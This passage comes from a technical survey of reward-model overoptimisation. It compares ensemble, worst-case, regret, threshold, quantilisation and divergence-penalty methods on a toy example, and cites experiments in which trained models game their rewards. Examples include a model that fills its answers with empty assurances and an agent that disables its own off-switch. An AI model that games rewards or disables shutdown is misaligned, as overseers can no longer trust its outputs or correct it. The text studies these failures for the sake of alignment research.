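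Afrin and Shihab also measured how much ensembles help with real reward models. In one audit, two small language models each wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and a reward model outside the ensemble judged the quality of the responses the ensemble chose. Moving from one reward model to a particular set of four reduced the overstatement of quality by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other. The gap in quality between the chosen response and the best available one shrank by only 10% and 16%. The four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The audit doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using more models and how much came from which models were used.

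A second audit fixed that by testing all 31 possible combinations of five reward models on school mathematics problems and checking the answers exactly. On the 120 test problems, averaging all five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). A correct answer was among the 32 candidates for about 37% of the problems, but the five-model average picked one for only 10%. None of the alternatives tested, including the worst-case rule and a method that gives correlated models less weight, clearly beat the plain average. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so these results are based on few correct answers.

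The same researchers tried to use two outside measures to guarantee a limit on the remaining error. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the guaranteed limit was no better than the one already set by the range of the scores. They calculate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

Checking the plan that the developer actually intends to use takes much less work, since one careful look at Exploit shows that it is worthless. A small amount of reliable information can also help a lot during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics, using as its reward the probability that an evaluator model gave to the answer being correct. Accuracy rose above 90%, but with longer training it collapsed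 while the reward kept rising, because the model learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be right. Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. When the researchers went back to one evaluator and gave it the true answer for 1% of the prompts, accuracy fell only slightly.

An outside check works better as a veto than as a fourth candidate, and the developer has to apply the veto before the filter. Adding the check as a fourth candidate would bring Sound back to the front, but Exploit would stay there too, since it still scores higher than Sound under the other three. If the developer filters first and then rejects Exploit, only Tuned-1 and Tuned-2 are left, because the filter has already removed Sound, which Exploit dominates. Deleting Exploit from the full list and running the filter again restores Sound.

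## Choosing one plan from the front conservatively

The Pareto filter keeps Sound, Tuned-1 and Tuned-2 from the original five plans but does not rank them, so the developer needs another rule to choose one. Conservative rules avoid plans that any model scores badly, because a plan that exploits an error in one model may score badly under the others.

### Five rules applied to the example

The simplest rule is to take the plan with the highest average score, $\bar J(p)$. It isn't conservative, because one very high score can make up for several low ones. Under this rule, the choice is Tuned-1, which averages 8.33 against 7 for Sound.

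The worst-case rule looks only at each plan's lowest score and takes the plan for which that is highest:

$$\max_p \min_i J_i(p).$$

It picks Sound, whose lowest score is 7. Modest and Default have a lowest score of 5, and the two tuned plans have a lowest score of 2.

A variance-penalised rule maximises $\bar J(p) - \lambda V(p)$, where $\bar J(p)$ is the plan's average score across the models, $V(p)$ is the variance of those scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. Tuned-1's scores have a variance of 68.2, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ its result falls from 8.33 to 1.51. Sound's three scores are identical, so its result stays at 7 and it wins. It would also win with any other $\lambda$ above about 0.02.

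Minimax regret compares each plan with the best available plan under the same model. The regret of $p$ under model $i$ is the score the developer gives up by choosing $p$ if model $i$ is right, and the rule minimises the largest regret:

$$\min_p \max_i \left[\max_q J_i(q) - J_i(p)\right].$$

Sound has a regret of 13 under model 1, because Tuned-1 scores 20 there. Tuned-1's largest regret is 8, under model 2, so this rule picks Tuned-1. The rule does no better if the developer allows random mixtures. It then follows Tuned-1 about 69% of the time and Tuned-2 the rest, which lowers the largest regret to 5.5 by combining the two worst plans on the list.

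Finally, a no-loss test accepts a plan only if it scores at least as high as Default under every model. Sound and Modest pass, and both tuned plans fail. The developer then picks among the plans that pass, or stays with Default if none pass.

The table also shows what happens when the search finds Exploit, which scores 9 under every model and is worth nothing.

| Rule | Choice from the five plans | Choice with Exploit added | Can it choose a dominated plan? | What the models must share |
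|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Tuned-1 | Exploit | No | Unit |
| Worst-case | Sound | Exploit | Only in a tie | Unit and zero point |
| Average minus 0.1 × variance | Sound | Exploit | Yes | Unit and zero point |
| Minimax regret | Tuned-1 | Tuned-1 | Only in a tie | Unit |
| No loss against Default | Sound or Modest | Exploit, Sound or Modest | Yes, unless a further rule excludes it | Nothing |

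Minimax regret avoids Exploit only because it still prefers Tuned-1, which is worth 1.

### Dominance and scale

The average rule always chooses a plan on the front, but the worst-case rule can rate a dominated plan equal to one that dominates it. If Sound weren't available, for example, Modest and Default would tie at 5, although Modest dominates Default. Comparing the second-lowest scores, and then the third-lowest if necessary, settles such ties in favour of the dominating plan. Minimax regret can produce similar ties, because it counts only a plan's largest regret.

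The variance penalty can select a dominated plan even without a tie. Suppose a plan scores 7, 7 and 23. It dominates Sound, but its variance is 56.9, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ its penalized score is 6.6 and it loses to Sound's 7. The plan loses because one of its scores is higher, which is helpful if the 23 is an error and harmful if it is correct. A developer can prevent this by running the Pareto filter first and applying the penalty only to the front.

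The no-loss test accepts some dominated plans, such as Modest. But any plan that dominates an accepted plan also passes the test, so the accepted plan with the highest average is always on the front.

None of these methods helps against Exploit, which dominates Sound. The variance penalty can lead to a dominated plan, but it does not penalise Exploit because the reward models agree on that plan.

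The rules also differ in how much they depend on scale. If the developer divides all of model 1's scores by ten, the average rule and minimax regret both switch to Sound. Subtracting 10 from all of model 1's scores doesn't change the choice under those two rules, but it makes both the worst-case rule and the variance-penalised rule pick Tuned-1, the latter by 3.7 to 1.4. The no-loss test compares each model's scores only with that model's score for Default, so the models don't need a common scale.

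Reward models trained on comparisons have arbitrary zero points, which can differ from one prompt to the next. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term in training that pushes the two scores in each compared pair towards a sum of zero. Rescaling the models after training may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab note that a model can be well calibrated overall and still score every response to one prompt too high, which then looks like disagreement between models.

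### Tests with language models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic test of whether these rules stop a language model from exploiting its reward models. To make it practical to score a great many responses, they followed an earlier design by Gao and colleagues and used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of the true objective. They had the gold model label pairs of responses, then used the labels to train smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters. Since human judges often disagree, they repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with different random seeds.

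In one set of tests, a language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and the ensemble chose one. Ensembles raised the gold score of the chosen response by up to 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to 75% when some labels were flipped. As the number of responses grew, the gold score never fell under the worst-case and variance-penalised rules, but it eventually fell under the average rule when some labels were flipped.

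Exploitation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two conservative rules reduced it but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, this penalty had to be 20 times larger to have the same effect, and at that size it also held back real improvement. With noisy labels, the reward models' disagreement grew about 2.5-fold during training on their average score, but only about 20% during training with the variance penalty.

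Coste and colleagues give a simple reason to expect the worst-case rule to work: it is enough that one model in the ensemble doesn't overrate the response. Suppose this holds for the chosen plan $p$. Its true value is then at least its lowest score, which is at least as high as Default's lowest score because the rule preferred $p$:

$$J^*(p) \;\ge\; \min_i J_i(p) \;\ge\; \min_i J_i(\text{Default}).$$

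So if the models also score Default correctly, the chosen plan is no worse than doing nothing new. The guarantee holds in the five-plan example, since Sound is worth 7 and its lowest score is 7. All three models overrate both tuned plans, but this does no harm because the rule doesn't choose them. The guarantee fails with Exploit, and searching for plans with a high lowest score favors plans like it.

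These results were a good start, but the test was easier than real use in one respect. Randomly flipped labels add noise without teaching the reward models a consistent preference for, say, long answers. Human judges may have such preferences, and if the gold model has them too, the experiment counts them as true quality.

Later work confirmed that ensembles usually beat single reward models, but it weakened the case for extreme caution. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation and the minimum, and found that the minimum did worse overall. Coste and colleagues had varied only the fine-tuning of their reward models, which gives less protection than varying the pretraining. In Afrin and Shihab's mathematics audit, the worst-case rule didn't clearly beat the average.

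Afrin and Shihab's analysis also explains why a variance penalty can be aimed at the wrong target. Recall their split of each model's error into a part $c$ that all $k$ models share and a part $u_i$ that belongs to one model. The expected disagreement between the models is

$$\frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

which leaves out $c$, the part that averaging doesn't reduce. Take three models. If $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 3$ and nothing is shared, the expected disagreement is 2 and averaging cuts the error's variance to 1. If instead $\mathrm{Var}(c) = 3$ and the models have no errors of their own, they never disagree, and the variance of the average's error is 3. The penalty is then largest for the ensemble with the more reliable average. It is still useful against a plan like Tuned-1, where one model's error is so large that averaging over three models doesn't remove it.

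### What caution costs

All the conservative rules can reject a good plan because one model underrates it. If model 2 mistakenly gave Sound a 1, the worst-case rule would choose Modest or Default instead, losing 1 or 2 points of true value. The risk grows with the number of models. If each model has an independent 5% chance of scoring a good plan below Default, the plan passes the no-loss test 86% of the time with three models but only 21% with thirty. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, expect that in a system with dozens of objectives, "no action" would win most of the time under a strict worst-case rule.

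A deeper objection is that caution is unnecessary if the developer has described the uncertainty well. Suppose that exactly one of the three models is right and that each is equally likely to be right. A plan's average score is then its expected true value, so choosing Sound over Tuned-1 gives up 1.33 in expectation. A developer might still prefer Sound to avoid a bad outcome, but that choice would reflect an aversion to risk rather than correct the models.

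Regan and Boutilier's experiments support this objection. They compared the worst-case rule with minimax regret on 20 random decision problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. The program started with only an upper and a lower bound for each reward. Answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular reward was at least 5, then narrowed these bounds, and the program chose a policy again after each answer. Policies chosen by minimax regret lost much less true reward than those chosen by the worst-case rule. On average they were nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the method could prove its policy optimal after fewer than 100.

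Part of the regret method's advantage came from better questions. In a larger problem, about dividing computing resources between two servers, it needed questions about only 12% of the possible state-action combinations, compared with 68% for the worst-case method. The regret method focuses questions on uncertain rewards that could change the decision, whereas the worst-case method focuses them on how bad the outcome might be, even where no other policy would do better.

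But in these experiments the true reward always lay within the bounds. When it does, minimax regret guarantees that no other policy beats the chosen one by more than the chosen policy's largest regret. In the five-plan example, none of the models is right about Tuned-1, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Sound's true value exceeds Tuned-1's by 6, which is within the limit of 8, but nothing ensured that it would be. The choice between the average, regret and the worst case therefore depends mostly on how likely the true objective is to be among the candidates.

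Asking questions can help even when the candidates are wrong. Sound's largest regret, 13, comes from model 1's score of 20 for Tuned-1. If a careful judge says that Tuned-1 is worth less than 10, the developer can lower that score to 10. Sound's largest regret then drops to 3, and minimax regret selects Sound.

### Thresholds and soft maximin functions

Researchers who build agents with several objectives have looked for rules that protect against large losses without giving up every gain. One approach ranks the objectives by priority and sets a level at which each is good enough. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the calculation for a car that learns to drive. It replaces each estimated score by

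$$\hat Q_i = \min(\tau_i, Q_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the threshold for objective $i$. The agent compares actions on the most important objective and moves to the next only to break ties. Without thresholds, lower-priority objectives would hardly ever matter, because exact ties are rare. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that several learning algorithms converge to policies that are optimal under a strict priority order, and they use the method to impose safety constraints.

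If every threshold is set at Default's score of 5, the rule leaves three of the five plans tied (Sound, Modest and Default), so it works like the no-loss test. Comparing their full scores then puts Sound first. Without thresholds, a priority order starting with model 1 would pick Tuned-1, and one starting with model 3 would pick Sound. A developer who doesn't know which model to trust has no basis for choosing the order.

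The order is easier to justify when one objective is for safety. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) gave agents a primary reward for a task and a second reward for limiting changes to their surroundings. The second reward comes directly from observing the environment, so nobody has to list the possible kinds of damage. The agents first try to bring this reward up to a threshold and then maximise the primary reward.

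Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, replaced the threshold with a smooth curve. They add up transformed scores, and the version that performed best overall, called SFELLA, uses

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0,\\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The curve gives each further gain less weight and each further loss more, so the sum behaves like a softened worst-case rule. Because the curve always rises, a dominating plan has a higher total, so the rule picks a plan on the front.

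With scores measured from Default, Sound becomes (2, 2, 2) and has a total of 3.3. Tuned-1 becomes (15, −3, −2). Its gain of 15 adds only 2.8, while its losses of 3 and 2 subtract 19.1 and 6.4, for a total of −22.7. Exploit beats both with a total of 4.8.

The curve's effect depends on the size of the units as well as on whether the models share them. If the developer divides every score by 100, all the scores fall on the nearly straight part of the curve around zero, so the rule behaves like an average and picks Tuned-1.

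Smith and colleagues tested the approach on four small grid worlds from the work on low-impact agents. In two of them, the agent carries bottles and sometimes drops one, and in the breakable version it can't pick up a dropped bottle. In Doors, it can take a short cut through doors that it ought to close behind it, and in Sokoban it has to move a box without wedging it in a corner. The primary reward covers only reaching the goal quickly. A performance score hidden from the agent also subtracts points for damage, such as 50 for each bottle left on the ground. The table gives the average hidden score during 5,000 learning episodes and after learning.

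| World | Plain sum | Threshold on impact | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.5, then 27.4 | 1.8, then 36.0 | 6.5, then 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.8, then 43.7 | 27.1, then 43.6 | 28.0, then 43.6 |
| Doors | −0.5, then 25.0 | 3.9, then 43.0 | 4.4, then 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −15.0, then −4.0 | 10.8, then 40.0 | −10.3, then 4.4 |

Both nonlinear rules clearly beat the plain sum in breakable bottles and Doors. SFELLA learned faster than the threshold method in three worlds but did far worse in Sokoban. In breakable bottles, the threshold method sometimes stalled for about 2,000 episodes because, while the agent was still exploring, any action that would finish the task carried too great a risk of a dropped bottle. SFELLA always gives the task some weight. When Smith and colleagues rounded SFELLA's estimates of the primary reward to the nearest 100, its average score during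 learning in breakable bottles fell to −40.

They had expected the smooth curve to be less sensitive to changes of scale, but the results were mixed. Multiplying the primary reward by anything from 0.01 to 100 hardly affected what the threshold method eventually learned, because it uses the primary reward only to rank actions that are equally good on impact. SFELLA's final score in Sokoban rose from 4.4 to 40 when they divided the primary reward by 100. When they divided the impact reward by 100 instead, both methods did as badly as the plain sum in Doors and Sokoban.

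In these worlds the second objective accurately measured the damage that the primary reward left out, so the results are about balancing two informative objectives. They don't show what happens when several candidate rewards are wrong, and Smith and colleagues leave for future work whether using several objectives makes any one of them harder to exploit.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

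Extra reward functions can also limit an agent's side effects without being guesses at the true objective. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals later. Write $R(s,a)$ for the main reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q_i(s,a)$ for how much of auxiliary reward $i$ the agent could still earn afterwards. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

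$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

For example, an agent that breaks a machine can no longer earn any reward that requires the machine. The penalty can therefore discourage the agent from breaking it, even if the main reward doesn't account for the damage.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds, using randomly generated auxiliary rewards. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner where it got stuck for good, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. An agent that had the penalty and planned several steps ahead avoided all three mistakes and passed the other two tests. As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough in the crate world.

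The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent penalised only for losses still disabled its off-switch, because it could earn more of almost any reward by staying on than by being switched off. Too large a penalty keeps the agent from doing its task. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never went to the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and any chance of earning auxiliary reward.

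This method limits the damage an agent does while pursuing a wrong objective and gives people a better chance to correct the objective afterwards, but it doesn't make the objective more accurate. If a worthless plan like Exploit leaves the agent's future options unchanged, the penalty is zero and the plan's score doesn't change.

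## Limiting how far scores are pushed

Exploit displaces Sound because the filter treats a 9 as better than a 7. A developer can instead cap every model's scores at a level that is good enough, as the thresholds for the self-driving car do, but without ranking the models by priority. A limit of 6 changes the table as follows:

| Plan | Scores capped at 6 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 6, 6, 6 | 0 |
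| Sound | 6, 6, 6 | 7 |
| Modest | 6, 6, 5 | 6 |
| Default | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Tuned-1 | 6, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Tuned-2 | 2, 6, 3 | 1 |

Sound and Exploit now tie, and both dominate the other four plans. The cap removes the tuned plans because a very high score from one model no longer keeps a plan on the front. A random choice from this front is worth 3.5 on average, compared with 0.67 without the cap.

The cap has to be set at the right level. Exploit dominates Sound again if the cap is above 7, and Modest and Default join the tie if it is 5. A cap also hides real differences in quality, so a plan that deserved its 9s would get no extra credit for them. Sometimes this loss is acceptable. The method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) requires only that a safety score pass a threshold, because maximising the score could make responses overly cautious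 and weaken their reasoning.

Something other than the capped scores must then separate Sound from Exploit. An outside check would work, and so would closeness to known behaviour if people often choose plans like Sound and rarely plans like Exploit. Maximising another learned score is riskier. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that sample many responses, discard those that a learned safety model scores below a threshold, and return the one with the highest learned reward. If 1% of samples are unsafe responses that pass the threshold and earn more reward than any safe response, the system returns an unsafe response 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. Both learned models can still be very accurate on average, because such responses are rare.

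### Training each reward to a target

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for the right limits by experiment in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of several other measures of wording and variety as a stand-in for the true objective.

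Training on either reward alone first raised the average quality score and then lowered it. Moskovitz and colleagues call the reward's value at the peak its proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best level for one depends on the level of the other. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to the quality scores measured at many pairs of reward levels. The surface's highest point differed from the two separate proxy points and worked better as a target.

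Their best method keeps the policy $\pi$ as close as possible to the original model $\pi_0$ while holding each reward at its target $\theta_i$:

$$\min_\pi D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) = \theta_i \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $D$ measures how much the two models' outputs differ. Each reward's weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls once the reward exceeds it, going below zero if necessary.

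This method did slightly better than one that only required each reward to reach its target, and both beat ordinary training on a weighted sum. It was also more stable than ordinary training when both ran three times as long. Maximising the rewards with a constraint against exceeding their targets worked less well, probably because training became unstable. The targets had to be precise. Quality levelled off too low when they were 10% below the proxy points, and over-optimisation reduced it when they were 10% above.

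Finding the targets took ten training runs. A search that adjusts the targets during a single run twice as long also did well, though it sometimes settled on a local optimum. Every version requires measuring the true objective occasionally. The experiment covers only two rewards and one small model.

A policy can also meet targets for average scores while sometimes choosing Exploit. One that chooses Exploit a quarter of the time and Default otherwise averages 6 under every model but is worth only 3.75. An even mixture of Sound and Default has the same average scores and is worth 6.

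### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to use known behaviour directly. The abstract of her paper, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), illustrates the danger with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

Her alternative, a quantiliser, starts from a base distribution, such as the plans people ordinarily choose. It ranks the plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution. With $q = 1$ it copies ordinary behaviour, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

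Suppose people choose Exploit 1% of the time, Sound 19% of the time and the other plans the remaining 80% of the time, and the developer ranks plans by their lowest score.

| $q$ | Chance of Exploit | Chance of Sound | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 95% | 6.65 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 80% | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

A quantiliser never multiplies a plan's probability by more than $1/q$. So if $L(p) \ge 0$ is the harm that the score leaves out, its average obeys

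$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[L] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[L].$$

The forum post *when to use quantilization* sets out Taylor's proof that no other rule with the same limit on probabilities achieves a higher average score. A rule that raises a plan's probability above that limit has a weaker guarantee, since all the harm might lie in that plan. A rule that adds a familiarity bonus to each plan's score and picks the highest total has this problem, because it tends to choose the same plan every time.

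The guarantee holds only if plans can be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. If unseen benefits can also be huge, a quantiliser might lose them by lowering the probability of choosing the plans that bring them, and only copying the base distribution has a guarantee. If unseen harm is small and bounded, maximising may be the better choice.

*When to use quantilization* concludes that realistic uses have yet to be tested in experiments. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reports a small early test, in which an agent moved around a grid with one, two or four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. Ordinary learning agents could not overcome the corrupt reward, but quantilising helped. Picking evenly at random among the high-scoring tiles would earn 0.45 on average with one good tile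 and 0.72 with four, so the method works best when good plans greatly outnumber bad ones among the highest-scoring options.

Quantilising limits performance, because a quantiliser can't choose anything that the base distribution never produces. Lowering $q$ raises scores but weakens the guarantee.

### Penalties for leaving a base policy

The usual penalty for moving away from the original language model is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi(p)/\pi_0(p))$ over the responses that the new policy gives. Maximising the average score minus $\beta$ times this divergence leads to the policy

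$$\pi(p) \;\propto\; \pi_0(p)\, e^{J(p)/\beta}.$$

Exploit scores 2 points more than Sound, but Sound is 19 times as common in the base distribution above. With $\beta = 1$, Sound remains 2.6 times as likely as Exploit, but lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 makes Exploit 2.9 times as likely as Sound. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the true reward departs further from the ideal as the reward model's error grows and the penalty shrinks.

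How much divergence to allow depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that in a simple model with normally distributed rewards, $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ can raise the true reward by roughly no more than a constant times $\sqrt{\min(K, \ln M)}$. The divergence limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, although $\ln M$ fitted almost as well. Over that range $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises by only 40%, so 500 times as much data justifies only a modest increase in search. As in Coste and colleagues' tests, the judge that labelled the comparisons also measured the true reward, so any bias in its judgments counted as quality.

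#### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true value plus error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the chance of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward and stay arbitrarily close to the base policy, but are no more useful than it.

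The construction makes responses with errors above a very large threshold $t$ slightly more common. If these responses appear with probability $10/t$, they add at least about 10 points to the average score. The table shows the resulting KL divergence for two kinds of error.

| Chance of an error above $t$ | Divergence, $t = 1{,}000$ | Divergence, $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
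| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the second policy behaves like the original model 99,999 times out of 100,000, so the penalty barely increases. The same gain always requires a divergence of about 10 when the tail is light.

Replacing the penalty with a strict threshold doesn't solve this. Kwa and colleagues prove that if heavy-tailed errors are independent of true value, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the threshold rises, the responses above it eventually become no better on average than unfiltered ones. A quantiliser with a tiny $q$ samples this way, so it would gain nothing under these conditions.

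Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value are much less dangerous. With such errors, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if true value has no upper bound. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. For one of them, a search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to exploit. Using the best result 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35. But language models over-optimise their reward models in practice, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors are not independent of true value. Exploit fits that explanation, since it has high scores but a low true value.

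Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, because a response with a tiny probability can then no longer add much to the expected reward. But the cap can introduce a new error, such as giving a trading system no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

#### Penalising where a policy leads

For an agent that takes many steps, comparing actions one at a time can miss large changes in outcome. In *Correlated Proxies*, a system doses insulin for simulated patients under a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less each time looks like a small change, but it eventually pushes glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing the policies' lists of visit counts, $f$, addresses this problem.

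The method assumes that proxy and true reward have a correlation of $r > 0$ over the situations that a base policy $p_0$ visits. For any policy $p$ that does nothing the base policy never does,

$$\frac{J^*(p) - J^*(p_0)}{\sigma^*} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(p) - J(p_0)}{\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma^*$ are the spreads of the two rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $f_p/f_{p_0} - 1$ over the new policy's visits, and it penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. If $r = 0.9$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, a proxy gain of more than 0.44 spreads guarantees a true improvement. With $r = 0.5$, the gain must exceed 0.87. No comparable guarantee exists for almost any penalty on action probabilities alone.

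The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
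| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

The new penalty did better than the standard one in every task. For a chatbot that gives one response, the two ways of comparing policies are the same, so only the change from KL to $\chi^2$ mattered. These results use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, but a developer who can't measure true reward wouldn't know which strength that is. The method also needs an extra network to estimate the divergence. In the pandemic task, it recovered only about a ninth of the possible improvement over the base policy.

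Staying close to ordinary behaviour limits how much a search magnifies a mistake, but can't remove one that is already there. If 1% of the responses that pass a safety filter are unsafe, Wachi and colleagues' bound allows a policy with $\chi^2 = 1$ to choose unsafe ones up to 11% of the time, however many responses the system samples. A policy that copies the filtered responses exactly still chooses unsafe ones 1% of the time.

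### Stopping early

Another option is to stop training before the true reward starts to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derive a stopping rule from geometry. They treat each reward function as an arrow in the space of the lists $f$ and assume that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$.

1. Training begins by moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When it reaches the edge of what is possible, it has to turn and follow the edge.
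2. Suppose that the next step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's arrow. Its angle with the true reward's arrow is then at most $\varphi + \theta$.
3. The true reward can't fall as long as this sum is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\varphi \ge \sin\theta$.
4. The proxy's gain per unit of movement is $\cos\varphi$ times its greatest possible rate, so training should stop when the gain drops below $\sin\theta$ times that rate.

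For example, if the angle is at most 30 degrees, training should stop once the proxy rises at less than half its maximum possible rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this stopping rule on small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops optimization as soon as reward might fall under any reward function within the angle, even though reward would keep rising under most of them.

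The rule depends entirely on the assumed angle. If the true angle is larger, training may do as much damage as it would without the rule. A developer can estimate the angle from expert judgements of true reward, but not from agreement among the reward models.

### Testing on requirements the system has not seen

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, build thresholds into the definition of the problem. They describe what people want as a large collection of requirements, each consisting of a loss function $\ell$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and a highest acceptable loss $\tau$. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern comfort on ordinary roads and another might concern collisions in hazardous situations. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of when success on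 a sample carries over to new cases. The aim is to find a system $p$ that minimises

$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(p,x)] > \tau\,\Big],$$

the chance of failing a requirement drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$. Once the car is comfortable enough, extra comfort can't make up for collisions. The main question is then whether a system that meets its training requirements also meets others from the same distribution.

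Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method for meeting the training requirements. It repeatedly trains a model on a weighted average of the losses, raising the weights of the requirements that the model fails. For each use, it then picks one of the trained models at random. The method works if some model meets every requirement by some margin and training can find a nearly optimal model for any weights. It could take a great deal of computation. With 100 requirements and a net margin of 0.1, the theorem guarantees success at 95% confidence only after about 24,000 rounds, each of which trains a model.

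Testing a finished system is easier to analyse. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua first measure failure by the squared amount by which a loss exceeds its threshold, with all losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. To estimate how much worse the system does on the whole distribution than on its training requirements, within $\epsilon$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \right\rceil \text{ new requirements, with } k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\epsilon} \right\rceil \text{ examples of each.}$$

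Limiting the error to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 freshly drawn requirements with 10 examples each. The method tests the training requirements equally often, for a total of 70,120 examples. An error of 0.1 is large on this scale, since a system that missed every threshold by 0.3 would have an average squared failure of only 0.09. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. A more elaborate estimator needs far fewer examples as the error shrinks, but in the worst case any method still needs roughly 100 times as many requirements.

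A simpler test accepts the system only if it passes every sampled requirement. With 60 sampled requirements and 35 examples of each, a system that misses more than 10% of all requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. The test may reject good systems, because a system that only just meets a requirement can fail it by chance.

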